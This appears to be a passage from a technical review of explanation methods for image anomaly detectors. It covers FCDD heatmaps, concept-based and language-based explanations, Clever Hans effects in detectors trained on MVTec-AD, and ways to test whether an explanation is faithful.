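An early design of this kind for images is Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), which Liznerski and colleagues introduced in 2020. It modifies the hypersphere classifier to turn an image into a coarse grid of numbers instead of a single vector. Each number depends only on a limited patch of the image, called its *receptive field*. The patches stay limited because the network uses only convolutional and pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, and omits fully connected layers, which would combine values from across the whole image.

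If φ(X) is the grid for an image X, the map and the anomaly score are

A(X) = √(φ(X)² + 1) − 1 and s(X) = the sum of all cells of A(X)

where the square and the root apply to each cell separately. A grid with the four values 0, 0, 0.5 and 3 gives the map 0, 0, 0.12 and 2.16. The score is 2.28, and the last cell supplies 95% of it. Training uses the hypersphere classifier's loss with the average of the map in place of the distance, so it pushes every cell towards zero on normal images. For factory photographs, Liznerski and colleagues made artificial anomalies by adding coloured blobs to pictures of good parts.

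FCDD's map sums exactly to the score without any propagation rules or chosen baseline. But the map is much coarser than the photograph, so FCDD enlarges it by drawing a Gaussian bump for each cell at the centre of the cell's receptive field, scaling the bump by the cell's value and adding up all the bumps. The bump's shape is fixed because normal training images have no defect outlines from which the network could learn a better one. The bump is highest at the centre because a pixel's influence on a cell generally fades with distance from the centre of the receptive field. It still peaks there when a scratch lies near the edge.

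Widening the bump made the heatmaps highlight defects better on MVTec-AD. The usual measure of this is pixel AUROC, the probability that a random defect pixel is brighter in the heatmap than a random normal one. It rose from 85.7% to 92.2% as the width setting grew from 4 to 14. The width does not affect the anomaly score, so this gain in plausibility came entirely from how the map was drawn.

### Localization then and now

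FCDD averaged 92%, the best result for a detector trained without real defects, ahead of 89% for its closest rivals. Its scores ranged from 98% for leather to 81% for pills, with screws at 86%. Liznerski and colleagues then added one outlined defect of each type to the training data, or three to eight images per category. The average rose to 96%, and pills reached 97%.

FCDD's restricted network detected anomalies nearly as well as the hypersphere classifier. It averaged 95% AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 94% on 30 classes of larger photographs, compared with 96% and 97% for the classifier. Gradient maps for the hypersphere classifier mostly showed "centered blobs", which Liznerski and colleagues considered useless as explanations, but they judged the maps by eye. A blob doesn't help an inspector, but it could still be faithful if the network used the whole middle of the image.

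Newer methods score higher than FCDD on localization. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) reports a pixel AUROC of 98.3% on MVTec-AD. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 97.3% for its own method and 97.9% for a competing one. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) found that PatchCore reached 97.1% even with 16 normal images per product.

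Pixel AUROC makes weak maps look better than they are, though. Lee also tested a map that was the same bright spot in the centre for every image, and it scored 76% because photographers tend to put the product, and therefore its defects, near the centre. Scores on this benchmark should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 76% rather than the 50% expected by chance.

High scores on MVTec-AD also don't carry over to harder images. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) found that PatchCore separated defective from good images with an AUROC of 98.6% on MVTec-AD but 64.4% on the newer MVTec AD 2. On the newer images, even a perfectly faithful map would often explain a wrong score.

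### Small patches make clear maps

Liznerski and colleagues trained six networks on MVTec-AD to test how the size of the receptive field affects the map. The receptive fields ranged from about a sixteenth of the image to all of it.

| Width of receptive field, in pixels | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|
| 53 | 88% |
| 91 | 85% |
| 129 | 79% |
| 167 | 76% |
| 205 | 75% |
| 243 | 75% |

With the largest patches, the map is about as good as Lee's fixed spot, although the two studies processed their maps differently. A similar test on CIFAR-10 measured detection instead, and AUROC was 93.3% with patches 18 pixels wide and 92.4% with patches as wide as the whole image (32 pixels).

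So a network can detect anomalies well even when its map is a poor guide to where they are. The cells still sum exactly to the score, but when every cell depends on the whole image, a cell's position no longer indicates where the evidence was. Relevance propagation had the same weakness, since shares that add up to the score can still be in the wrong places. FCDD's maps are useful because each cell depends on only a small patch of the image, as well as because the cells sum to the score.

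Small patches rule out comparisons between distant parts of the input, a drawback that CIFAR-10 doesn't reveal. Suppose the two-sensor detector's map has one cell per sensor, and each cell depends on that sensor alone. The natural choices for the cells are x₁² and x₂², so the faulty reading (0, 2) gives the map (0, 4) and a score of 4. The healthy reading (2, 2) gives (4, 4) and a score of 8. The explanation is perfectly faithful, but the detector now ranks the healthy machine as more anomalous than the faulty one.

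If both cells can use both sensors, they can hold the whitened coordinates, and the map for (0, 2) becomes (1.05, 20). The detector works again, but the cell with the value 20 represents the disagreement between the sensors and doesn't single out either one.

### A location is not a cause

Even with small patches, a bright cell shows only where the score arises. A bright patch on a screw's thread could be rust, missing metal or a reflection. Location is sometimes enough, as when FCDD's maps highlighted watermarks in photographs of horses, but it was not enough for the coloured digits, where the maps did not show that the colour was wrong. When Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD with acorns as the normal class, a red barn and white snow scored as anomalous. They concluded that colour affects the detector's scores, but they had to compare several images to reach that conclusion.

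Other detectors with maps of their own have the same limit. An autoencoder's score is its total reconstruction error, so the error at each pixel is already a heatmap. Liznerski and colleagues found these maps reasonable, but the autoencoder's AUROC was only 59% on CIFAR-10. Such maps can still be more reliable than attributions for the same model. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of its input, on sound recordings. The model's error map was the most reliable explanation in tests of faithfulness and agreement with human annotations, ahead of several gradient-based methods, but the model detected anomalies slightly less well than an ordinary autoencoder.

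An error map shows where the output is wrong, which may not be where the cause is. Suppose a detector predicts each of two sensors as 0.9 times the other. At the reading (0, 2), the errors are −1.8 for sensor 1 and 2 for sensor 2, and their squares are 3.24 and 4, so the map assigns 45% of the score to sensor 1 and 55% to sensor 2. But both errors come from the same disagreement between the sensors. Setting sensor 2 to 0 removes both errors, and raising sensor 1 to 1.8 removes the first and most of the second.

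PatchCore's map shows how far each patch is from its nearest stored neighbour, but in the basic version only the largest distance determines the image's score. If a screw has two scratches, the map can highlight both, although erasing the dimmer one would not change the score. The distance also combines every difference between the patch and its stored neighbour into one number, so a change in colour and a change in texture can look equally bright on the map.

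For tabular data, *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) introduces TCCM. This detector trains a network f on normal records to output −z for each record z, the vector that would move it to the origin. The anomaly score is the length of the error f(z) + z, and each component of the error serves as the importance of one feature. The paper tests these importances on artificial anomalies made by shifting one to three features by 15 to 20 standard deviations. Because the features were independent and the shifts so large, looking for extreme values in each record would have found the same features.

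*Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching* (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026) compared TCCM's built-in importances with SHAP values for the same model on four datasets. On simulated network traffic with 290 features, the two top-ten lists shared five features. On descriptions of faces with 39 yes-or-no attributes, where bald people were the anomalies, the lists shared two, fewer than the 2.6 expected by chance. SHAP ranked "chubby" and "gray hair" highest, while TCCM's built-in importances ranked "arched eyebrows" and "bangs" highest.

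Neither list is a ground truth, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. TCCM's importances show which features of the record the network handles badly, whereas SHAP estimates which inputs raise the score. SHAP's list seems more sensible for baldness, but the detector's AUROC on the faces was only 64%, and it may have relied on eyebrows.

### Explanations made of concepts

Concept-bottleneck models try to provide the cause that heatmaps leave out. The network scores an image on a list of named concepts, then calculates its verdict from those scores alone. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) presents CONVAD, a detector of this kind for industrial images. Its concepts for hazelnuts include "hole", "visible ink" and "dark interior". Each concept's contribution to the verdict is its score multiplied by a learned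 weight, and the explanation ranks the concepts by the size of their contributions. An inspector who sees that there is no hole can correct the score for "hole", and the verdict changes accordingly.

Normal images don't show what a defect such as a hole looks like, so CONVAD learns its concepts from real defects or from artificial ones made by an image-editing model. With artificial defects only, its average AUROC on MVTec-AD was 81%, compared with 86% for a version of PatchCore that uses the same type of image network. Its AUROC on metal nuts was 66%, because the artificial defects did not resemble the real ones. With all the real defects in the training data, the average reached 96%.

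The concepts also don't explain every verdict. Because a fixed list of concepts can miss new kinds of defects, CONVAD has a second branch that produces a heatmap and can flag an image by itself. The concept branch drives the verdict in about 90% of cases. Other ways of combining the branches raised the AUROC from 81% to as much as 91%, but agreement with the concept branch fell from 87% to 77%. Stropeni and colleagues kept the less accurate version because the explanations are faithful only to the concept branch.

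A concept score is itself the output of a deep network. If a shadow causes a high "hole" score, the explanation correctly attributes the flag to that score, but an inspector will look for a hole that isn't there.

Stropeni and colleagues also ran an online study with 32 graduate students and researchers, who gave 582 responses. Participants saw a product image, a system's prediction and its explanation, and said whether the prediction looked correct and whether the explanation helped. An explanation that a participant found at least partly helpful counted as effective if the participant correctly judged whether the prediction was right, and as misleading if they misjudged it. Two of the systems, AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, use language models to explain their predictions in sentences.

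| System | Rated fully helpful | Effective | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD | 55.6% | 73.5% | 3.1% |
| Anomaly-OV | 59.2% | 60.7% | 11.7% |
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 33.2% | 18.4% |

The low figure for misleading explanations is encouraging, but the systems were not compared under the same conditions. They mostly explained different images, and only CONVAD and AnomalyGPT came with heatmaps. Their error rates also differed, which directly affects the results. If a system is right 95% of the time and its users always answer that the prediction is correct and the explanation helpful, its explanations would count as 95% effective and 5% misleading even if they were blank. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows which system people liked and whose predictions they judged well, but not whether the explanations caused the better judgments.

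### Counting parts

Some defects have no anomalous patch. A bag of screws that is missing one of its nuts contains only normal nuts, so a map built from small patches has nothing to highlight. Researchers call these defects *logical anomalies*, as opposed to structural ones such as scratches. The benchmark MVTec LOCO contains both.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, add counting to a detector that otherwise compares appearance. Their system gives an existing image-segmentation model the names of the expected parts, such as "screw" and "nut", and counts what it finds. It then measures how far each count is from the average for normal images, giving less weight to counts that vary a lot even when nothing is wrong. Four other branches, two of which use PatchCore memory banks, compare appearance. The system divides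 each branch's score ŝ by that branch's 99th percentile on normal images and combines the results:

S = (Σ ŝ⁶)^(1/6)

The sixth power makes the strongest branch dominate the total. If one branch scores 2 and the other four score 1, the total is 2.02. An explanation can therefore name the strongest type of evidence, and for a logical anomaly it also reports a count, such as "label: 0 vs. 2". An inspector can check this count in seconds, which is an advantage over a heatmap.

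But the reported count may not be the reason for the flag. Two of the appearance branches also belong to the logical group, and if one of them triggers the flag, the explanation still gives the most unusual count. This could happen fairly often, because the other branches can detect many logical anomalies without counting. Removing the counting branch lowers AUROC on these anomalies only from 89.0% to 85.6%.

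Li and colleagues describe their explanations as largely faithful because the system named the correct type, logical or structural, for 73.8% of anomalies. This test compares the explanation with the benchmark's label, not with the detector's behaviour. If the detector flagged a missing nut because of an odd texture, the faithful answer would be "structural", but it would count as an error because the benchmark labels a missing nut as logical. The system's counts of small, similar parts are also unreliable. It gave different nut counts for two normal bags with identical contents, and its AUROC on logical anomalies in screw bags was only 77.2%.

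### Explanations in sentences

Language models can describe a defect in ordinary sentences, but these descriptions are hard to check. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, evaluated 11,586 descriptions that 11 models wrote about images from MVTec-AD and MVTec LOCO. Their program extracts the verdict, the type of defect and its location from each description and compares them with the benchmark's labels. It counts a location as correct if it overlaps the outlined defect on a grid of nine cells.

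The program gives each text a completeness score and a score that Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. If the verdict is correct, faithfulness is 1 when nothing in the description is wrong, 0.5 when either the type or the location of the defect is wrong, and 0.25 when both are. Completeness is higher when the description includes correct details. A model that writes only "there is a defect" about a defective screw therefore scores 1 for faithfulness and 0.5 for completeness. Both scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

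Explanations from models built for anomaly detection were not significantly better than those from general-purpose models. They averaged 0.503 for faithfulness and 0.543 for completeness, compared with 0.439 and 0.514 for the general-purpose models. All the models did poorly on logical anomalies, where completeness ranged from 0.36 to 0.49.

These figures measure how accurately the models describe the images, which Lee points out is plausibility, not faithfulness. The program doesn't check how a model reached its verdict. If two models write "scratch on the thread" about the same scratched screw, they get the same score, even if one flagged the screw because of the background and its description, though accurate, doesn't explain the flag.

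A written explanation can contradict the verdict it accompanies. *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) used two language models to judge if explanations supported a system's own decisions, regardless of whether those decisions were correct. The judges found support in only 43% to 44% of cases for a method called "Probe + Caption", compared with 78% to 79% for a general-purpose model without special training.

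De Santis and colleagues tie their descriptions more closely to the detector. PatchCore compares each patch with its nearest neighbour in a memory bank, and they train a second network to express the difference as a sum of a few recurring patterns. A language model then describes each pattern and labels it as a sign of an anomaly or as a distraction, such as glare. Because the patterns are parts of PatchCore's own calculation, the researchers can remove one and recompute the score. Removing the pattern described as "upside-down (flipped) packet label" lowered one anomalous image's score by 42%.

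Suppressing the distractions and amplifying the signs of anomalies raised the average AUROC over 40 product categories from 87.2% to 88.6%. Doing the same with randomly chosen patterns lowered it to 85.5%. This is good evidence that the labels carry information about the detector, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are worded correctly. For example, the "flipped label" pattern might respond to a colour visible only on flipped packets, and De Santis and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses. The method also needs some anomalous images.

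Lee's main experiment shows that a model's own map can locate defects well without showing which parts of the image affect its answer. The model, Clef-flash, answers yes-or-no questions about images and is not a one-class detector. Lee examined its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to later calculations. In one part of the model, attention matched the defect outlines well, with a pixel AUROC of 86%. Lee then replaced small blocks of each image with normal material and recorded how much the model's confidence in a defect fell. The correlation between attention and these drops was 0.03.

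The drops from single blocks are a noisy measure, which may explain part of the low correlation. But replacing all the defective blocks reversed 76% of the detections, compared with 3% for the same number of other blocks, so the decision clearly depended on the defect. Lee also retrained the model's final stage to make its attention match the outlines of artificial defects. This raised the attention map's pixel AUROC from 39% to 90%, but its correlation with the drops remained at zero, so the better map was no better as a guide to the decision. In FCDD, training on outlines changes the score along with the map, because the score is the sum of the map.

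## Do explanations show detectors relying on the wrong evidence?

FCDD's anomaly score is the sum of its explanation map, so a map that highlights something irrelevant points to a fault in the detector rather than in a separate explanation method. In 2020, Liznerski and colleagues used this property to check whether a one-class detector could correctly flag anomalous images based on irrelevant features.

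This is called the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts apparently vouched for him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the person asking the question did not know the answer. Hans had been responding to cues that people gave without meaning to, which *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes as changes in expression and posture. Counting his correct answers could never have revealed this, just as AUROC cannot reveal what evidence a detector relies on.

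### Watermarks and fences

The best-known case in machine learning comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined a classifier for PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures have a watermark in the lower left corner. The classifier used the watermark to recognise horses and failed without it.

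Liznerski and colleagues adapted this to anomaly detection. They trained FCDD with everyday photographs as the normal data and horses as the anomalies, so a detector that had learned what horses look like should highlight horses. In some photographs, FCDD's map highlighted the watermark and gave the rest of the picture low values. In others it highlighted bars, grids and fences, because many of the horses were jumping over bars or standing in fenced areas.

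The evidence consists of example pictures. Liznerski and colleagues did not count how often the effect occurred, or erase the watermarks and score the pictures again. Their set-up also made the effect likely, because the training data included labelled horses, from which the network could learn that a watermark is a sign of a horse. The classifier that treated blue as the sign of an anomaly learned its shortcut in the same way.

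A detector trained only on normal images could not learn this association. It might still flag a watermark, but only because no training image had one. The watermark would then be a real departure from the training data, and whether it counts as wrong evidence would depend on what the user wants to find.

### A score for the Clever Hans effect

Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the effect in the three detectors they explained with relevance propagation. They tested the detectors on altered handwritten digits and on MVTec-AD. The autoencoder and the "deep one-class" detector are deep, but the kernel density estimator is not. Unlike Deep SVDD, the "deep one-class" detector takes its MVTec-AD features from an existing image classifier. The researchers tuned its whitening step on a validation set containing some anomalies.

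Both datasets show which pixels are anomalous, so the researchers could compare each heatmap with the true answer. They measured the match by cosine similarity:

match = Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ / (‖r‖ · ‖g‖)

Here rᵢ is the heatmap's value at pixel i, with negative values set to zero, and gᵢ is 1 inside the defect's outline and 0 outside. The match is 100% if the heatmap is equally bright across the whole defect and dark everywhere else, and 0% if it misses the defect completely. The *Clever Hans score* is the detector's AUROC minus the average match, so a score near 100 means the detector is almost always right while its heatmaps highlight something else.

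The table gives the three highest scores for each detector on MVTec-AD. The last column follows from the other two.

| Detector | Product | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Implied match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32 |
| | Grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10 |
| | Zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 8 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 26 |
| | Grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8 |
| | Wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 24 |
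| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20 |
| | Screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 12 |
| | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 18 |

Individual heatmaps show the wrong evidence each detector used. For a zipper that had come open, the deep detector's heatmap mostly marked the border between the fabric and the white background. For a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's heatmap marked fine details near the edge. For a piece of wood with small holes, the density estimator's heatmap marked the stripes of the grain.

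The Clever Hans score is hard to interpret because it subtracts the heatmap's match from the detector's AUROC, and the two have different baselines. A useless detector has an AUROC of 50%, while a useless heatmap can have a match of 0%. A detector that guesses at random can therefore get a Clever Hans score of 50 if its heatmap is also useless. This problem affects the published results. One of the density estimator's three worst cases on the digits is "spatter", with a Clever Hans score of 31.0, but the AUROC is 44.5%, which is worse than chance, so the score can't show that the detector is right for the wrong reasons.

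The Clever Hans score also rises with detection accuracy, even if the heatmaps stay the same. The deep detector has the highest scores in the table, but its heatmaps match the outlines about as badly as those of the other two. Its AUROC averages 87.9% over all 15 products, compared with 63.6% for the density estimator and 63.1% for the autoencoder. That difference alone adds about 24 points to its score.

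### Causes in the design of the detector

FCDD learned about watermarks from its training data. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the failures in their own study come from the detectors' design and that more data would not remove them.

For the density estimator they give a mathematical argument. In images with thousands of pixels, the squared distances to the training images tend to be nearly equal. If they differ by little compared with 1/β, where β is the estimator's width setting, then no training image stands out as the nearest, and the soft minimum turns into an average (plus a constant). That average can be rewritten as

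(1/N) Σⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + (1/N) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average of the N training images. The last term is the same for every input, so the detector in effect compares each image with the average image. Averaging many photographs of wood blurs out the grain, so the grain of any real piece of wood counts as a deviation.

If the same thing happened to the sensor that normally reads about −3 or +3, the average would be 0, and the anomalous reading of 0 would get the lowest score. Whether the approximation holds depends on β. One could test it by comparing the density estimator's ranking of images with their ranking by distance from the average.

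An autoencoder has a different weakness, because its score makes sense only if the reconstruction is a normal version of the input. A very unusual input can produce a reconstruction that resembles neither the input nor anything normal, and the difference between input and reconstruction then has little to do with the anomaly. In one test, the researchers reduced digits to their outlines, which turned the inside of each stroke from white to black. The heatmap marked only the outlines and not the changed interiors. On the contaminated bottle, the contamination was apparently easier for the network to reproduce than the fine detail at the edge.

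The deep detector takes its features from an image classifier, and image classifiers become insensitive to variation that doesn't help them tell their classes apart. Some anomalies may consist only of such variation. More photographs of good zippers would not help the detector find them, because its features stay fixed.

### Averaging the detectors

Because the three detectors have different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues tried combining them. They rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, then averaged the three scores for each new image. An image can still get a high average if only one detector gives it an extremely high score.

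On MVTec-AD, the combination had a lower AUROC than the deep detector alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score. The researchers ranked it first on the two measures together. This ranking overrates the combination, because a five-point drop in AUROC lowers the Clever Hans score by five points even if the heatmaps do not change.

The better argument for averaging is that the combined heatmaps covered more kinds of features and overlapped the real defects more often. Kauffmann and colleagues expect such a detector to cope better with new data, but they did not test this, and a factory that switched to it would lose some measured accuracy.

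### Is the detector wrong, or the heatmap?

A perfectly accurate heatmap can match the outline of a defect poorly, because a detector may need only part of the defect. Suppose a scratch covers 100 pixels and the heatmap is evenly bright on 10 of them, along the edge, and dark everywhere else. The match is only 32%, although the edge is good evidence of a scratch. A heatmap that is uniformly bright over the whole image also gets 32% if the defect covers a tenth of the image.

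This probably explains why the deep detector's match was only about 40% on the digits with inverted stripes, where its heatmap mainly marked the edges. The toothbrush match of about 20% could have the same cause, or the detector could be relying on the wrong evidence.

A mismatch between the explanation and the defect can also come from the explanation method. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) tested an autoencoder-based detector on MVTec-AD's hazelnuts and screws, where it was right on 90% of the hazelnuts and 80% of the screws. The researchers explained its results with SHAP and with LIME, which divides an image into segments and estimates how much each one contributed to the result. On a hazelnut with a small hole in the middle, LIME highlighted the border of the nut. When the researchers redrew the segments to follow the outline of the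 hole, LIME located it better. The detector had not changed, so much of the error in the explanation came from the segments.

On another hazelnut, which had a cut in its shell, both methods highlighted the top of the picture, where the detector had reconstructed the image poorly. Rashid and colleagues conclude from such cases that the detector often flags items for wrong or misleading reasons. That may be true, but LIME explained the average squared error, while the detector's actual anomaly score is the largest error at any single pixel. A region with many small errors can dominate the average without containing the largest error.

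A map can miss the defect even when the decision clearly depends on it. This happened with the attention map from the final stage of Lee's question-answering model. When Lee hid the entire image from the attention in that stage, no decisions changed. Information about the image was reaching the decision by another route, so the map showed a part of the model that had little effect on the decision.

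### Dividing the score by frequency

A heatmap is much stronger evidence if it leads to a testable prediction. Kauffmann and colleagues tried this in a 2024 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

Their main detector, D2Neighbors, is not deep. Like the density estimator, it takes a soft minimum of squared distances between raw pixels. The researchers measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of defects it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. They kept the five MVTec-AD products (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood) on which D2Neighbors had an F1 of about 0.9 or more.

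Relevance propagation showed that most of the anomaly score came from pixels in the defect, but a noticeable part came from the background. The researchers divided the score by frequency as well as by pixel to find out what the detector was responding to in the background.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from one pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern an image contains. The patterns vₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between an image x and a training image u can be written as

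‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))²

The distance is the same as before, but each term now belongs to a frequency instead of a pixel. If an image has only two pixels, and they differ from those of the training image by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 10. The first pixel contributes 9 and the second contributes 1. When the same distance is divided by frequency, the coarse pattern measures what the two differences have in common, (3 + 1)/√2, and contributes the square of that, 8. The fine pattern measures how they differ, (3 − 1)/√2, and contributes 2.

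For D2Neighbors, the background contributed to the score mostly through high frequencies, which include details such as toothbrush hairs, specks on the pills and wood grain. The defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. If the score depends on such fine detail, the detector should fail when the detail disappears.

### Changing the resizing method

The researchers had shrunk the photographs with a fast, crude method that leaves jagged, noise-like detail. They then switched the test images to a method with antialiasing, which smooths this detail away. The new images look cleaner, and a factory could easily make the same change in a software update.

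D2Neighbors' F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and it missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a detector may treat every item as normal when there is less noise in the data.

PatchCore, which uses features from a deep pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The researchers then repaired both detectors by blurring the input first, in both training and use, so that neither could respond to the finest detail.

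| Detector and product | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, blurred | New resizing, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, average of five | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, pills | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PatchCore, average of five | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| PatchCore, toothbrushes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
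| PatchCore, wood | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This is much better evidence than a mismatch with an outline, because the heatmaps pointed to high frequencies, removing them caused the failure, and making the detector ignore them prevented it.

Another result fits the same explanation. Squaring the differences between pixels reduces the influence of weak noise spread over the whole image. Suppose a defect changes 10 pixels by 1 each, while noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1 each. If the detector adds up the plain differences, the noise contributes 100 and the defect 10. With squares, they contribute 10 each. With fourth powers, the noise contributes 0.1 and the defect still contributes 10. The new resizing should therefore affect a detector that uses plain differences the most, and its F1 did fall furthest, from 0.93 to 0.74, while the F1 of the version with fourth powers fell from 0.91 to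 0.83.

### Wrong evidence or an outdated threshold?

The experiment shows that D2Neighbors' score depends on fine detail, but not that the detector used this detail to tell defective items from good ones.

According to Kauffmann and colleagues, the new resizing lowers the anomaly score of every image. With the old method, noise in both the test image and the stored training images adds to the distance between them. The new method leaves noise only in the stored images, which roughly halves its contribution. Suppose the noise adds 10 to every score, a defect adds another 4, and the threshold is 12. Good items score 10 and defective ones 14, so the detector classifies every item correctly. After the change, good items score 5 and defective ones 9, so the detector misses every defect. The defect separates the two groups by 4 both before and after the change, so lowering the threshold to 7 would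 make the detector perfect again.

AUROC would help distinguish an outdated threshold from reliance on the wrong evidence because it does not depend on a threshold, but the preprint reports F1. The blur would fix either problem, so its success doesn't show which one occurred. Either way, a factory that changed its resizing software without checking the threshold would miss a quarter of its defects.

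F1 also overstates the original performance. The test sets for the five products contain 403 defective images and only 100 good ones, so flagging every image would give an average F1 of about 0.88. On capsules and pills, D2Neighbors did no better than that. Across the five products, its F1 of 0.92 and miss rate of 4% imply that it wrongly flagged roughly half of the good items.

The evidence is weaker for PatchCore, although a factory would be more likely to use that detector. The researchers computed relevance maps only for D2Neighbors, so they had no heatmap showing that PatchCore relied on high frequencies. Most of PatchCore's decline also comes from one product, toothbrushes, without which its average F1 falls only from 0.93 to 0.91.

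Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that PatchCore's features no longer register the thin, bent hairs of a defective toothbrush after antialiasing. If so, the detector fails because it has lost valid evidence, not because it relies on the wrong evidence. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the repair, a blur that smooths the images even more yet raised the F1 on toothbrushes to 0.98. A more likely cause is the mismatch between jagged training images and smooth test images, which the blur reduces. Training PatchCore on the smoother images would be a good way to test this.

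The blur may not suit every product. PatchCore did slightly worse with it on wood, and a strong enough blur would hide a hairline crack. D2Neighbors did not originally do badly on any of the five products, so the results give little indication of how the repair works elsewhere.

### Shortcuts in pretrained features

The features that PatchCore and similar detectors take from pretrained networks can themselves rely on shortcuts. The 2024 preprint gives an example from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP's features for two photographs of garbage trucks were similar, and the explanation of that similarity highlighted a printed logo in the corner.

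They then built a classifier for eight types of truck on these features. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they added a similar logo to every test photograph, and more than half of its errors were other trucks mislabelled as garbage trucks. Removing the few channels that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0%. Although this was a classifier, a nearest-neighbour anomaly detector using CLIP's features would measure distances in the same space, so it might treat a new label on a box as a bigger deviation than a dent.

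### Changes in lighting and position

De Santis and colleagues later examined PatchCore itself, dividing its deviations from normal into 64 patterns for each product. On average, the language model labelled about 22 of these patterns as signs of an anomaly and 41 as distractions. In one example, suppressing a glare pattern lowered the anomaly score of a normal can by 29%.

On average, the labels agreed with how the detector behaved. Suppressing a pattern labelled as a sign of an anomaly lowered the scores of defective images more than those of good ones, while suppressing one labelled as a distraction had a similar effect on both. Much of what PatchCore responds to therefore seems to raise scores without helping to separate defective items from good ones.

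They also tested PatchCore on RobustAD, a set of real photographs of three products taken under different lighting, positions and backgrounds. Its average AUROC fell from 87.5% under the original conditions to 60.7% under the new ones. On circuit boards it fell from 89.3% to 39.4%, so good boards usually got higher anomaly scores than defective ones. AUROC does not use a threshold, so an outdated one can't explain these results.

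Suppressing the distractions and amplifying the signs of anomalies raised the average under the new conditions to 66.0%, which recovers about a fifth of the loss. When the patterns were chosen without descriptions, by how well each one separated good from defective calibration images, the average was 56.4%, which is worse than leaving PatchCore alone. The descriptions therefore seem to contain information about which evidence will still be valid when conditions change.

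However, a simple linear classifier that De Santis and colleagues trained on the normal images and the same calibration images reached 64.8% under the new conditions, nearly as much as the edited PatchCore. Both methods use examples of defects, which the unedited PatchCore does not. A photograph taken in new lighting differs from every normal training image, and a detector cannot learn from normal images alone that this difference is harmless.

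## How can the faithfulness of an explanation be tested?

If a heatmap marks the border of a zipper instead of the part that has come open, either the detector relies on the border or the heatmap misrepresents what the detector relies on. Comparing the heatmap with an outline of the defect can't show which, because the comparison leaves out the detector. A test of faithfulness has to either change the input and recompute the anomaly score or change the network and recompute the explanation.

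### Agreement with the defect

Pixel AUROC, the attribution error that Sipple and Youssef used, and the score that Wang and colleagues call faithfulness all measure plausibility. Wang and colleagues' score correlates at 0.94 with expert ratings on MVTec-AD.

A faithful explanation can do badly on such a comparison. Kauffmann and colleagues (2018) made two-panel images. In the normal images, the left panel held a handwritten digit of one class, such as zero, and the right panel was blank. In one group of anomalies, both panels held a digit from some other class, so the researchers expected a correct explanation to mark both. The explanation of a one-class SVM marked both panels. The explanation of a simpler density estimator, which treats every pixel separately, largely ignored the left panel, and the researchers called it partial.

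The density estimator's score is a constant plus

Σᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and variance of pixel i in normal images. Its explanation simply lists the terms of this sum, so it is perfectly faithful. The right panel is always blank in normal images, which makes the variance there tiny, and any ink on the right outweighs everything on the left. The explanation correctly showed that the score hardly depended on the left panel. Kauffmann and colleagues do trace the problem to the detector's score, but the test itself only shows a mismatch.

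A map can also do well without reflecting any detector, as Lee's fixed bright spot did with its pixel AUROC of 76%.

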